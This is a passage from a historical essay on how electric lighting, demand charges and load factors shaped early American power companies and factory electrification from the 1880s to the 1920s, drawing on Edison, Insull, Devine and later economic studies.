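But people who wanted to drive machinery cared about energy. At 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, running a one-horsepower (0.746-kilowatt) motor for an hour would have cost about 15 cents if the motor wasted nothing, and nearly 19 cents if it was 80 per cent efficient. Upton had estimated in 1880 that supplying current from steam-driven dynamos would cost the company 2 cents per horsepower-hour. A mill with its own large steam engine needed no dynamo and could presumably get power for about that much, so it would hardly have paid seven times as much for electricity.

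A steam engine was less suited to someone who needed a hoist for only a few minutes an hour, because it needed attention and a fire even when it was doing little work. Edison's notebook calls small steam engines "inconvenient".

Few factory owners would have been charged 15 cents, because companies had separate rates for motors. Edison was thinking about such a rate before he had built a commercial power station. In October 1880 James Russell, who was compiling statistics for him, replied that electric elevators would be universally used at the price Edison had named for power, according to the catalogue summary of Russell's *Letter* to Thomas Alva Edison. The price of light still shows how much more customers would pay for a kilowatt-hour when it came as light.

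### Why light came first

Edison envisaged electricity powering motors as well as lamps. This contradicts Gould's explanation that early central stations earned their money from lighting because, apart from arc lamps in the streets, no one at the time envisaged any other use for electricity. Edison's canvassers counted elevators, and Russell's letter discusses what customers would pay to run them. Edison also saw that motors could even out demand across a city, writing in his notebook, "Generally poorest district for light, best for power". The letter and notebook date from the time, while Edison's statement that he had allowed extra copper in the mains for hoists and printing presses is a later recollection.

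Gould's statement better describes where people expected the money to come from. Upton's income estimate has no line for motors. The company rated its dynamos by the number of lamps they could run, and connected no motors on customers' premises until 1884. Small-town companies that bought Edison's equipment may well have thought only of lamps. So lighting justified the investment, as in version (b) of the claim, but Edison, who designed the network, had other uses in mind from the beginning.

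If motors were part of the plan, something else must explain why lamps came first. There were several reasons:

- Light was worth a lot per unit of energy. Customers would pay 20 cents for a kilowatt-hour of it, which could cover the cost of expensive new equipment that large users of power had no reason to pay for.
- The market already existed, and gas customers' bills told Edison what he could charge.
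- Switching was easy. At the *New York Times*, electricians attached a bronze arm to each gas fixture and hung a lamp from it. The paper's reporter thought that nine people in ten would not have known the difference, except that the light was brighter and steadier. Replacing an elevator's engine was a much bigger job.
- Customers for light were close together. The company's mains passed 946 buildings, which works out at about 19 gas jets per building. The same streets had one elevator for every ten buildings or so. With copper costs rising as the square of the distance, this mattered a great deal.
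- Motors were not ready. Martin recalls a few small ones on the market in Pearl Street's early days, made for batteries or arc-lamp circuits, and calls the business "utterly trivial".

The last obstacle was temporary, and Frank Sprague and other inventors were soon selling better motors. Even if those motors had been available in 1882, lighting would probably still have come first, at least in a district like this one, because the other four reasons would have been just as strong. Elevators could have provided useful extra income, but the canvassers had found 200 gas jets for every elevator.

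In 1890, motors remained a minor source of income for New York State's central stations. According to Martin's figures, current for motors brought in $102,754, about 2.5 per cent of the stations' total income of $4.17 million. Arc lamps still brought in more than incandescent lamps, $2.27 million compared with $1.59 million.

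## Power companies look for daytime customers, 1885–1917

A lighting business leaves its machinery idle for most of the day. At Pearl Street in 1883, the average lamp seems to have burned for about three hours a day, but the company had to pay interest on its boilers, dynamos and copper whether or not they were in use. Power companies therefore had a reason to look for customers who wanted electricity at other hours.

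### What idle machinery costs

Engineers measure idleness with the load factor, the average load divided by the peak load over a period. Watkins (1921), in *Electrical Rates*, finds a station's average load by dividing its yearly output in kilowatt-hours by 8,760, the number of hours in a year. A station that produces 876,000 kilowatt-hours in a year has an average load of 100 kilowatts. If its peak is 1,000 kilowatts, its load factor is 10 per cent.

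The cost of a kilowatt-hour is then:

unit cost = F ÷ (8,760 × load factor) + running cost

F is the annual fixed cost per kilowatt of peak load. It covers interest and other expenses that stay the same however little the company sells. The running cost is mainly coal. With illustrative values of $30 for F and 1 cent for the running cost:

- at a load factor of 10 per cent: $30 ÷ 876 + 1 cent = 4.4 cents
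- at a load factor of 40 per cent: $30 ÷ 3,504 + 1 cent = 1.9 cents

The company can gain from a new daytime customer who pays much less than 4.4 cents a kilowatt-hour. Suppose a workshop uses 876 kilowatt-hours a year, all in the daytime, at 2 cents each. It pays $17.52, and serving it costs the company $8.76. The remaining $8.76 goes towards fixed costs that lamp customers would otherwise cover alone.

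*The Development of Scientific Rates for Electricity Supply* (Hopkinson, Greene and colleagues, 1915) reprints an 1892 lecture in which the British engineer John Hopkinson did a similar calculation for a station that could supply 40,000 lamps. Keeping the station ready all year, with the boilers warm and staff on duty, would cost £28,010. Running it at full output day and night would cost £59,250, only about twice as much. By his figures, a kilowatt-hour cost 7.7 pence if customers used the full supply for one hour a day and 0.65 pence if they used it all the time.

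Gas companies had less of this problem because they could make gas all day and store it for the evening. Hopkinson compared a £60,000 gasholder then being built in Manchester with batteries that could store enough electricity to give the same amount of light. The batteries would have cost £280,000, needed frequent repairs and wasted at least a fifth of the energy. Power companies had nevertheless copied the gas companies' flat price per unit, which did not vary with how long a customer kept the machinery busy.

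### Motors on the lighting circuits

Frank Sprague left his job with Edison in 1884 to make motors that could share a circuit with lamps. A motor tends to slow down when a hoist or a printing press puts a load on it. Sprague gave his motor's magnet a second coil, which weakened the magnet slightly as the motor drew more current under load. Weakening the magnet makes this kind of motor run faster, which offset the slowdown and kept the speed nearly constant. By late 1886, about 250 of his motors were in use.

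In Chicago, motors soon took a large share of the current. According to figures Platt reproduces, motors used 20 per cent of the energy the Chicago Edison Company sold in 1889, roughly its first full year of business, and 39 per cent in 1891. Their share fell to 24 per cent in 1898, or 27 per cent including the company's separate circuits in outlying districts. By 1902 it had risen to about a third.

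These figures do not fit a simple sequence in which lamps come first and motors gradually take over. Motor users bought nearly three times as much energy in 1898 as in 1891, but lighting customers bought six times as much. Part of the increase in lighting came from the company's purchase of a rival with many arc lamps. Leaving arc lamps out of the 1898 total still gives motors only 29 per cent, however, so the purchase does not explain the whole fall. The depression that began in 1893 may have discouraged workshops from buying motors. (The table has no separate figure for arc lamps before 1892, so the earliest shares are less certain.)

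In 1893 motor users made up less than a tenth of the company's customers but took 28 per cent of its output, much of it during the day.

### Streetcars with their own power stations

Sprague also built an electric streetcar line in Richmond, Virginia, which opened in 1888 and encouraged other cities to replace their horses. Streetcars ran all day, and according to Platt, they soon became the largest consumers of electricity in the country.

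Lighting companies missed most of this business at first. Streetcars needed about 500 volts, several times what a lamp could take, and their lines ran for miles. Edison's low-voltage direct current was uneconomical to send more than about a mile and a half from the station. Streetcar companies therefore built their own powerhouses, so version (c) of the claim, taken literally, is false for early streetcars. According to Gould, electric railways still bought only a third of their power in 1912.

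Alternating current, which reverses direction many times a second, made it practical to share a station. Transformers, which are pairs of coils around an iron core, can raise its voltage so that thin wires can carry power a long way, then lower it at the other end. Rotary converters turn alternating current into the direct current that streetcars and Edison's older networks needed. A company with both devices could generate all its power in one large station and convert it locally for each kind of customer.

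The Chicago Edison Company began doing this in 1897. Its president, Samuel Insull, had come to America from England in 1881 as Edison's private secretary. *The Progress of Economic Power Generation and Distribution* (Insull, 1916), a speech to engineers at Yale, describes a substation that his company later built so that one of Chicago's elevated railways could close its own steam plant.

### A bill in two parts

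Insull had taken over in Chicago in 1892 and at first tried to cut costs by improving the machinery. His Harrison Street station, which opened in 1894, burned 3 to 5 pounds of coal per kilowatt-hour, compared with 10 to 14 at the old station. He also bought up his local competitors. Neither step made his current cheap enough to replace gas in homes or on-site generators in large buildings. Even well-off families often used electric light only in the parlour when they had guests, and otherwise used gas.

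In 1894, on a visit to England, Insull learned of a meter invented by Arthur Wright, who managed the municipal power station in Brighton. The meter recorded the customer's highest demand as well as the total energy used. Platt says it also recorded when the demand occurred, but Wright's method of charging didn't use the time. Insull sent his chief electrician, Louis Ferguson, to study the meter and began trials in Chicago in September 1897.

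The meter allowed the company to charge for standing ready and for energy separately. Hopkinson had proposed doing this openly, with one charge per kilowatt of the customer's peak and another per kilowatt-hour. Wright's method put both into the price of energy. Neufeld (1987), in *Price Discrimination and the Adoption of the Electricity Demand Charge*, shows with an example that the two come to the same thing. Take a customer who uses 300 kilowatt-hours in a month and never draws more than 1 kilowatt:

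- Hopkinson's method: $2.50 for the kilowatt, plus 300 kilowatt-hours at 5 cents = $17.50
- Wright's method: 50 kilowatt-hours at 10 cents (50 hours' use of the peak), plus the other 250 at 5 cents = $17.50

That customer pays an average of 5.8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Another customer with the same peak who uses only 60 kilowatt-hours pays $5.50, or 9.2 cents per kilowatt-hour. Economists call either arrangement a demand charge.

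An 1898 lecture to engineering students, published in Scientific American Supplement and apparently given by Insull at Purdue University, compares supplying electricity to lending money. Nobody would expect a bank to charge the same interest on a one-month loan as on a twelve-month one, and a customer who uses a dynamo for 100 hours a year ties up as much capital as one who uses it for 3,000. The lecture gives load factors for different kinds of customer, and the last column of the table applies the illustrative $30 and 1 cent to them.

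| Customer | Load factor | Unit cost |
|---|---|---|
| Haberdasher or small fancy-goods shop | 7% | 5.9 cents |
| Day saloon | 16% | 3.1 cents |
| Café or lunch counter | 20% | 2.7 cents |
| Large dry-goods store | 25% | 2.4 cents |
| Power users | 35% | 2.0 cents |
| All-night restaurant | 48% | 1.7 cents |

The company cared how steadily customers used current, whatever they used it for. By this measure, an all-night restaurant, which bought current for lighting, was a better customer than the typical motor user.

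In 1898 Insull introduced the new rates for both light and power. The average household's price fell from 19.5 cents per kilowatt-hour to 13.33 cents, and new customers got six lighting outlets free. Insull told other power company managers that he would accept a customer with a single 25-watt bulb, if anyone made one that small.

The new rates and the sales campaign brought in many customers but did not make the load steadier. Platt's figures for Chicago show that consumption rose by 152 per cent between 1898 and 1902, while the peak rose by 154 per cent. Dividing the average load by the peak gives a load factor of about 26 per cent in both years. The 1898 lecture gives 48 per cent, but that compares the average with the peak on a single day in December 1897. The yearly figure is lower because the long summer evenings reduce the average. Most of the new customers, like the old ones, wanted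 light in the early evening, so Insull's company still needed about as much machinery for each kilowatt-hour it sold.

### Peaks at different times

A company can also manage with less machinery if its customers' demand peaks at different times. The diversity factor, which measures this, is the sum of the customers' separate peaks divided by the peak of their combined demand.

Insull explained it in speeches in 1912 and 1914 with a study of electric service to a Chicago apartment block, listed in the source notes to Political Capitalism's *Expanding Horizons*. An invented block shows how the arithmetic works. Suppose that ten apartments each have a peak of 0.5 kilowatts and an average load of 0.04 kilowatts. One family has every lamp on at six o'clock, another at nine, and the ten together never draw more than 2 kilowatts. Then:

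- sum of separate peaks: 10 × 0.5 = 5 kilowatts
- diversity factor: 5 ÷ 2 = 2.5
- load factor of one apartment: 0.04 ÷ 0.5 = 8 per cent
- load factor of the block: 0.4 ÷ 2 = 20 per cent

The block's load factor is the single apartment's load factor multiplied by the diversity factor. At $30 and 1 cent, ten families with a generator each would pay 5.3 cents per kilowatt-hour. If they shared one generator, they would pay 2.7 cents without changing their habits or finding a new use for electricity.

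Electric elevators benefited in the same way. Elevators draw a heavy current for a few seconds and then none, so most power companies didn't want to supply them. Ferguson saw that if one station supplied hundreds of elevators, they would rarely all start at once. By 1901 the Chicago company supplied more than 400 downtown. It told other companies that running an electric passenger elevator cost $53.04 a month, compared with $276.26 for a hydraulic one. It was also easier to sell current for lighting to a building owner who had already chosen electric elevators.

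Insull made a much larger estimate in his Yale speech. If central stations supplied all the power used in the settled parts of the United States, he said, customers' separate peaks would add up to 68 to 70 million horsepower, but their combined peak would be only about 47 million, a diversity factor of about 1.5. Insull was arguing for regional monopolies, and his figure assumed that every factory and railway ran on purchased electricity, which was not the case.

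### The streetcar contracts

In 1902 Insull started offering streetcar and elevated railway companies very low rates. By 1909 a handful of these railways used almost twice as much energy as all his company's other customers combined. In his 1916 speech he put the load factor at 40 or 41 per cent.

Platt attributes the streetcars' value to their two peaks, in the morning and evening rush hours. But the evening rush overlapped with the Chicago company's own lighting peak, which came between four and eight. *Power distribution for electric railroads* describes the load on a very large system on a December day, with equal peaks at about nine in the morning and six in the evening, and an average load about six-tenths of the peak.

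Adding streetcars could therefore raise the load factor even if customers shared little machinery. Suppose that lamps and motors together peak at 100 kilowatts and average 26, while streetcars peak at 200 and average 120. If both peaks come at six o'clock, the company needs 300 kilowatts of capacity, the same as two separate companies would. Its load factor still rises from 26 per cent to 49 per cent (146 ÷ 300). Most of that increase comes from the streetcars' steadier load, and the lamps still need their own 100 kilowatts.

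The contracts also created enough demand to justify much larger machines. The biggest generating unit in Chicago had a capacity of 3,500 kilowatts in 1902, 5,000 in 1903 and 35,000 in 1915. Insull's company replaced its first four steam turbines within a few years, at a cost of more than a million dollars, and he thought the savings paid for this in about three years. By 1915 the company needed only 2.7 pounds of coal per kilowatt-hour. Lighting customers benefited from these machines, which a later use of electricity helped to pay for, though lighting alone could hardly have used all their capacity.

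### Ironing on Tuesday

Many smaller companies did not run in the daytime. Starting the boilers for a few customers could easily lose money, because the company had to pay for coal and wages even when it sold almost no electricity. Gould reports that, according to the 1907 census, some companies tested daytime service on Tuesdays, the traditional ironing day, hoping that families would come to want it every day.

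An electric iron was a good first product because it used a lot of power. Suppose an iron draws 500 watts, as much as ten 50-watt lamps, and a family uses it for two hours a week, or 52 kilowatt-hours a year. At 5.54 cents per kilowatt-hour, the average price of current for lighting in 1917, the family would pay $2.88 a year. If the family ironed in the morning, the company would spend 52 cents in running costs to serve it. If the family ironed at the company's peak, the extra half-kilowatt of capacity could cost another $15 a year, less any savings from diversity.

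In 1908 Insull's company offered 10,000 irons on free trial. Its salesmen also toured Chicago with an "Electric Cottage", a showroom on wheels full of lamps and appliances. Toasters and percolators were on sale too, although according to the census, electric heating and cooking could not yet compete with older methods on price. As late as 1917, Gould says, households still used electricity chiefly for light. The large growth in appliances came later, after many more homes had wiring.

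### Where the money came from

Lighting provided most of the industry's income throughout this period. In a federal survey of 1897–98, which Neufeld cites, arc and incandescent lighting together brought in 88 per cent of the income of companies that gave a breakdown. At three-quarters of the companies that responded, lighting brought in more than 90 per cent. A few large stations earned much of the income from other sources.

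Gould's figures from the census show how income from central stations' electric service changed after that:

| Use | Revenue, 1902 | Revenue, 1907 | Revenue, 1917 | Energy sold, 1917 | Price per kilowatt-hour, 1917 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 84.6% | 77.1% | 60.6% | 24% | 5.54 cents |
| Power for stationary motors | 12.0% | 17.5% | 34.5% | 62% | 1.22 cents |
| Electric railways | 3.4% | 5.5% | 4.9% | 14% | 0.77 cents |

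Light used 24 per cent of the energy in 1917 but brought in about 60 per cent of the revenue (24 × 5.54 ÷ 2.20), because it sold for 5.54 cents when the average price for all uses was 2.20 cents.

The census did not divide energy by use in 1902, but Gould's method suggests a range for lighting's share that year. If the price had been the same for every use, lighting would have taken 84.6 per cent of the energy, and if prices had differed in the same proportions as in 1917, about 52 per cent. Lighting's share therefore fell from at least half to a quarter in fifteen years, even though income from it quadrupled, from $70.1 million to $283.3 million. Sales to motor users grew much faster, from $9.9 million to $161.2 million, partly because some factories had trouble getting fuel for their own engines during the war.

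Version (b) of the claim, that light paid for the network, is therefore fairly accurate about revenue, even in 1917. But the figures do not show that lamp customers subsidised factories. A factory cost less to serve per kilowatt-hour because it took current in bulk, often at high voltage and for much of the day. In the earlier table, the illustrative cost of serving a small shop is about three times that of serving a power user, while the average prices in 1917 differed by a factor of 4.5. The cost of delivering current in small quantities to many buildings probably explains some of the remaining difference, and competition may explain some of it too.

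### Cost or competition?

Insull and Hopkinson defended demand charges on the grounds that customers should pay the cost of the machinery the company keeps ready for them. This argument fits the formula at the start of the section, and some variation in prices was unavoidable. Hausman and Neufeld (1989), in *Engineers and Economists*, think a uniform price would have been disastrous for power companies.

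But a demand charge is based on each customer's own peak, while the amount of machinery a company needs depends on the peak of its customers' combined load. A bakery that peaks at four in the morning adds nothing to that combined peak, and Watkins says that such a customer imposes no fixed charges directly. Under Wright's method, though, the bakery pays as much as a shop that draws the same current at five on a December afternoon. In *Demand Charges* (2020), LeBel, Weston and Sandoval make the same objection to the demand charges that American companies still use.

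Charging customers for their own peak demand could penalize even daytime ironing. At the rates in Neufeld's example, a household whose lamps draw at most 0.4 kilowatts and use 40 kilowatt-hours a month pays $3.00. If it also uses a 500-watt iron for eight hours a month, in the mornings with the lamps off, its peak rises to 0.5 kilowatts and its bill to $3.45. The extra 45 cents comes to about 11 cents per kilowatt-hour for current from machinery that would otherwise have stood idle.

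Charging by the time of day would have avoided this, and people in the industry knew it. The 1898 lecture mentions companies that used a two-dial meter to charge less at certain hours. In 1897 Ferguson suggested that Wright's rates should depend on when a customer's peak came. *Time-of-Day Pricing in the U.S. Electric Power Industry* (Hausman and Neufeld, 1984) describes sophisticated advocates of such rates among engineers, managers and economists, but they lost the argument. In an 1898 discussion of the two systems, Insull mentioned having a financial interest in Wright's patents.

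Neufeld argues that demand charges spread between 1905 and 1915 because they were an effective form of price discrimination, which means charging customers different prices for reasons other than the cost of serving them. A factory could generate its own electricity, but it would need a plant large enough for its own peak demand, whenever that came. A demand charge was based on that same peak, so it reflected what the factory would have to spend on its own plant.

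Suppose that two factories each have a peak of 100 kilowatts. One has a load factor of 20 per cent and the other 50 per cent. A plant of their own would cost them $40 a year per kilowatt, plus 1.5 cents per kilowatt-hour:

- load factor of 20 per cent: 3.8 cents per kilowatt-hour
- load factor of 50 per cent: 2.4 cents per kilowatt-hour

If the power company charges everyone 3.7 cents, it loses the second factory. If it charges 2.3 cents, it keeps both but gives the first a much bigger discount than necessary. A charge of $39 per kilowatt plus 1.5 cents per kilowatt-hour slightly undercuts both isolated plants. The company can publish this as one price list for all customers, which would have been useful as states began to regulate prices. Only Massachusetts had a commission to regulate them before 1907, but 33 states had one by 1915.

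Plenty of evidence shows that companies thought this way. Ferguson said in 1898 that winning large users from isolated plants would take a price of 4 to 5 cents, a figure he based on the competition. Insull's sales manager wanted to win the lighting of apartment-house hallways from gas without breaking the law against discriminatory rates, so he gave landlords a "commission" of 5 per cent off their hall lighting for each tenant they signed up, to a maximum of about 60 per cent. Even Hopkinson, in the lecture that set out the cost-based argument, saw no reason to price electric light much below gas unless a competitor was willing to.

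The cost-based account is more convincing for the 1890s, when most customers used current mainly for lamps on winter evenings. A customer's own peak usually came near the company's, which made it a fair guide to the cost of serving that customer. Neufeld's account better explains why demand charges became common later, as companies added motors, elevators and streetcars with peaks at other hours and a customer's peak became a worse guide to cost. The two accounts are compatible, because a company could profitably charge any price between its own costs and the most a customer would pay given the alternatives.

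Even with demand charges, some owners of isolated plants kept generating their own power. In 1916 Insull put the capacity of Chicago's isolated plants at 264,500 kilowatts, compared with 338,000 kilowatts for his company's light and power business. He told the engineers at Yale that he was inclined to think a regulator would one day order the owners of such plants to stop.

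## Electric motors in factories, 1883–1930

Power companies wanted factories as daytime customers, but most factories in 1900 already had a steam engine. To win them over, the companies had to offer something better than the engine and the shafts and belts it turned.

Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, describes how power reached the machines. The engine turned a metal shaft, usually three inches thick, that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of the floor. Belts connected this line shaft to shorter countershafts, and the countershafts to the machines. In multistorey buildings, belts also passed through holes in the floors.

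To start a machine, a worker pulled a lever that engaged a clutch or moved the belt onto a driving pulley. The shafts turned from morning until night, even if only one machine was working. By estimates from the period, turning them took between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power. Workers had to shorten stretched belts and fill the oilers that dripped onto the shafts, and a large plant had thousands of oilers. If a line shaft broke, every machine in the room stopped.

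The shafts also determined the layout. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to them, whatever order the work went in.

### One motor for the whole shaft

Factories probably began driving machinery with electricity in 1883. The simplest method, electric line-shaft drive, was to put a motor where the engine had been. The Ponemah textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, did this with current from a hydroelectric plant upriver. Its motors stood in the basement near the old engines, and one of them drove 1,200 looms. The mill left its shafts, belts and looms unchanged.

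Whether this saved money depended on the size of the factory. The engineer Louis Bell reported in 1891 that electricity was usually cheaper for small amounts of power, because small steam engines wasted so much fuel. A large factory did better with its own engine unless it could get cheap power from a distance, as Ponemah could.

### One motor for each group

In group drive, each motor turned a short shaft for one group of machines. General Electric's works at Schenectady, New York, was probably the first large factory to use it. By early 1892 it had 43 motors with a total of 1,775 horsepower, turning 5,260 feet of shafting, an average of 41 horsepower and 122 feet of shaft per motor. The management said that no other system could have distributed power economically over nearly twelve acres of floor, though the company sold motors and so had an interest in promoting them.

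General Electric soon sold alternating-current motors to a textile mill in Columbia, South Carolina. Two rival bidders had offered to generate direct current at the river to run a few large motors that would turn the mill's line shafts. General Electric's salesman, S. B. Paine, proposed 17 alternating-current motors of 65 horsepower each. They would hang from the ceiling, taking up no floor space, and would not give off sparks, which were dangerous in air full of lint. His bid was the most expensive, but the owners accepted it. Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues (2020), in *Powering Up Productivity*, add that the company designed these motors for the mill and that they were reportedly at least six times as powerful as any it had built before.

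A factory with group drive could run one department at night without turning every shaft in the building. A breakdown stopped only one group. The short shafts could point in any direction. In 1897 the Keating Wheel Company built a factory with six wings at right angles to the main building, a layout that would have been very awkward to drive from a single engine. Without belt holes in the floors, fire spread less easily, and many manufacturers paid lower insurance premiums.

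Within each group, though, the machines were still lined up along a shaft, and workers still had to tighten belts. Chest of Books' *Power Comparative Summary 1870 To 1900*, a reprint of census figures, lists 16,912 factory motors in 1900, averaging about 18 horsepower, which suggests that most of them drove several machines each.

### One motor for each machine

Unit drive did away with the shafts. Each machine had its own motor, which used power only when the machine was running.

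In the 1890s most engineers advised against this except for the largest machines, because it required so much motor capacity. Suppose that twelve machines each need up to 5 horsepower but never draw more than 10 between them. A single motor of 10 horsepower can drive the group, whereas separate motors need 60 horsepower in total. An engineer at General Electric, F. H. Penney, estimated in 1926 that unit drive typically took five to seven times the capacity. (As with apartments that share a generator, the combined peak was no higher, so the factory did not need a bigger one.)

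Machine tools were another obstacle, because their makers had designed them for belts. By 1904 several of the largest lathe manufacturers had adapted 30 per cent of their products for individual motors. A textbook from 1928 still described building the motor into the machine as a trend. Nobody collected figures on how many factories used each system, but Devine concludes from evidence like this that unit drive did not become the usual form of electric drive until after the First World War.

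### Why saving coal mattered little

Salesmen at first promised manufacturers lower coal bills. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 per cent, but fuel or purchased electricity made up only about 0.5 to 3 per cent of the cost of most products. Even including the equipment and labour needed to drive the machines, the cost of power was certainly less than a tenth of production cost and probably closer to a twentieth.

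In a hypothetical factory, a batch of goods costs $100 to make: $50 for materials, $2 for fuel and $48 for wages, buildings and equipment. Using a quarter less fuel saves 50 cents. If the factory instead gets 20 per cent more goods from the same workers, buildings and equipment, the $48 falls to $40 per batch, a saving of $8.

Unit drive could increase output in several ways:

- **Layout.** Manufacturers could arrange machines in the order of the work, which meant less carrying. They could also use floor space that the shafts had made useless for anything but storage. The US Government Printing Office, which switched to electric power in 1895, found room for 40 more presses without enlarging its building.
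- **Cranes.** Overhead shafts and belts had kept travelling cranes out of most of the factory. Lifting heavy work in and out of a machine by hand often took longer than the cutting itself, according to one engineer in 1895.
- **Light and cleanliness.** Belts cast shadows, got in the way of lamps, and kept greasy dust in the air. With the belts gone, some new factories had skylights.
- **Control.** Belts slipped under load, and a machine with two or three pulleys had only a few speeds. An operator could vary the speed of the usual direct-current motor three- or fourfold by adjusting a resistance.
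- **Growth.** A factory could add a machine or a new wing without rehanging its shafts.

Alternating-current motors were cheaper and simpler than direct-current ones but ran at nearly constant speed. This became less of a drawback as factories bought more specialised machines, which did one job over a narrow range of speeds.

S. M. Vauclain, superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works, said he would have installed motors even if they had needed several times as much power as shafts and belts. This was reasonable because power made up a twentieth or less of production costs.

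### The engineers' testimony

In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised manufacturers' reports. He said electric drive often raised output by 20 or 30 per cent with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers.

This may not have been typical. Crocker had co-founded a company that made electric motors, and one of its engineers took part in the same discussion. Manufacturers whose motors had disappointed them had little reason to tell a technical society about it. Firms often introduced electric drive in a new building, so any gain over the old works would include the effects of everything else that was new. Devine notes that productivity gains from unit drive were not automatic, and that its advocates at these meetings were probably well ahead of common practice.

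Devine's account relies heavily on such testimony. In his longer study of the subject, he explains that he used contemporary journals partly because there were few secondary sources and partly to see electrification as a witness would have. The journals are good evidence of how a motor could help a factory produce more, but much weaker evidence of how much the average factory gained.

### Motors and national productivity

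National figures avoid this selection, but they cannot isolate the effect of motors. The table compares motors' share of the capacity for driving factory machinery with the economist John Kendrick's indexes of output per hour of labour and per unit of capital. Devine reproduces both indexes.

| Year | Motors' share of drive capacity | Labour productivity (1879 = 100) | Capital productivity (1879 = 100) |
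|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

Labour productivity grew by about 1.3 per cent a year from 1899 to 1909 and 1.1 per cent a year over the next decade, then by 5.6 per cent a year in the 1920s. Capital productivity fell until 1919, then recovered to slightly above its 1899 level.

Motors therefore spread fastest in the decade when labour productivity grew most slowly. If electrification caused the later surge, something besides the number of motors must have changed around 1919. Devine argues that it was the move to unit drive, in which individual motors replaced group motors. One piece of evidence for this is that drive capacity in factories grew by 47 per cent between 1919 and 1929, while capital input grew by only 8 per cent. Unit drive would produce that pattern, since it takes several times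 the horsepower of group drive to do the same work.

The historian Alfred Chandler emphasised another change, the growth of large companies run by salaried managers, who coordinated the flow of materials and kept less stock. According to Devine, Henry Ford cut the time it took to turn ore at the mine into a finished car from 14 days to 3.4 in the early 1920s. Motors may have helped inside Ford's factories, but he also controlled mines, ships and railway freight.

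### Who generated the current

Whether lighting made factory motors possible depends partly on where the motors got their current. Atack and Bateman's *Power in manufacturing-horsepower of equipment* gives census figures that separate motors run on purchased current from those run on current the factory generated. The table's last column compares purchased current with all factory power, including steam and water.

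| Year | Share of motor capacity on factories' own current | Purchased current as a share of all factory power |
|---|---|---|
| 1899 | 63% | 2% |
| 1904 | 72% | 3% |
| 1909 | 64% | 9% |
| 1914 | 56% | 17% |
| 1919 | 43% | 32% |
| 1929 | 36% | 53% |

Before the First World War, most factory motors did not run on current from a lighting company. In 1899, 85 per cent of factories' own generating capacity was hydroelectric. By 1909, 71 per cent was steam, so many manufacturers were burning coal to make electricity when they could have driven their shafts directly with steam. They evidently thought electric drive was worth having even if they had to build the power plant.

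Version (c) of the claim, that the network built for light made later uses possible, is false for these factories, but lighting helped in other ways. Sprague designed his motors for lighting circuits, and General Electric and Westinghouse had built their businesses on lighting equipment before they competed for the Columbia mill. Early motors used the same direct current as the lamps, so a factory with its own lighting dynamo could also connect a motor to it, though no one seems to have counted how many did. Without lighting, manufacturers might have waited longer for good dynamos and for people who knew how to install them.

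Lighting companies were more useful to small firms. Many small firms had rented space in a large building, with power from the landlord's shaft, and could not afford a generator. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company began lending motors to manufacturers and installing them for free. Sarah Sheridan, its head of sales, used engineers to help sell the service, partly on the promise of higher productivity.

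Between 1914 and 1919, factories began to use more purchased electricity than they generated themselves. By Gould's figures, lighting still brought in most of central stations' income in 1917, so lamp customers were helping to support the companies that now supplied factories. Version (c) is therefore partly true of the period when productivity rose fastest. But alternating current and large steam turbines had made purchased electricity competitive, and in Chicago the turbines had depended on demand from streetcars.

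Some power companies sought factories as customers early. Damron (2025) notes in *Gains from factory electrification* that the Southern Power Company began investing in cotton mills in 1905 to sell them electricity. By 1929, North Carolina's cotton mills got 77 per cent of their power from purchased electricity, compared with 41 per cent in Massachusetts, where the industry was older and had more money tied up in existing equipment.

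### Estimates from counties

Economists have since tried to measure what electricity did for factories without relying on engineers' reports. Fiszbein and colleagues used census tables for 142 industries in 134 mostly urban areas between 1890 and 1940. They reasoned that cheap electricity should have helped industries that used a lot of power more than industries that used little, and that early hydroelectric plants made electricity cheap only nearby. For each census year they estimated:

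growth in output per worker since 1890 = γ × H × N + industry effect + county effect + error

H is the industry's national horsepower per unit of output in 1890, when factories had few electric motors. N is 1 if the county had a hydroelectric plant within 70 kilometres and 0 otherwise. The researchers want to know γ.

The two "effects" remove any advantage that all industries had near rivers and any advantage that one industry had everywhere. Suppose that output per worker in flour milling, which needs a lot of power, grows by 30 per cent near hydroelectric plants and 20 per cent elsewhere. In hat-making, which needs little power, it grows by 15 per cent near the plants and 12 per cent elsewhere. Flour milling's lead is 15 points near the plants and 8 points elsewhere, so the estimated effect is 7 points.

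Fiszbein and colleagues compared an industry at the 75th percentile of power use with one at the 25th. Being near a hydroelectric plant raised the first industry's productivity relative to the second's by 4 per cent by 1900 and by about 11 per cent by 1920. The gap then stayed roughly constant. They found no such gap in 1880. Factories in the affected industries also soon had more capital per worker, a smaller share of craftsmen and a wider range of occupations. When they compared industries nationally, ignoring location, the gains appeared only in 1930. They conclude that factories could reorganise quickly, but expensive or unavailable power had held most of them back.

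The estimate for 1920 is more convincing than the one for 1900. Motors supplied under 5 per cent of factory drive in 1899, so a 4 per cent difference in productivity seems large for that date. The main measure of N also uses a 1912 map of plants, some of which may not have existed in 1900. When the researchers used only counties with a plant in 1900, the results were much noisier, though gains still appeared by 1920.

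The study also has figures on electricity use by county and industry for only one year, 1920. Those figures imply that a 1 per cent increase in electric horsepower per dollar of value added raised output per worker by 1.5 per cent. At that rate, doubling electric horsepower per dollar of value added would nearly triple output per worker, which is hard to believe. Either the measure of electricity use is poor or being near a hydroelectric plant helped these industries in some other way.

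If the estimates are broadly right, they offer some support for version (c). According to census reports the researchers cite, street lighting and city transport created the most demand for purchased electricity in many places. Factories near the hydroelectric stations may therefore have benefited from plants built because of demand from other customers.

### Estimates from cotton mills

Damron tracked 714 North Carolina cotton mills individually, using the reports they made to the state between 1905 and 1926. The share using electricity rose from 5 to 83 per cent over that period. He compared each mill with itself before and after it adopted electricity, and used the other mills to allow for changes that affected the whole industry. Electrification raised output per worker by about 10 per cent. It raised total factor productivity, here the output from a given number of workers, spindles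 and horsepower, by about 9 per cent. Since the two figures are close, extra machinery and power explain little of the gain in output per worker.

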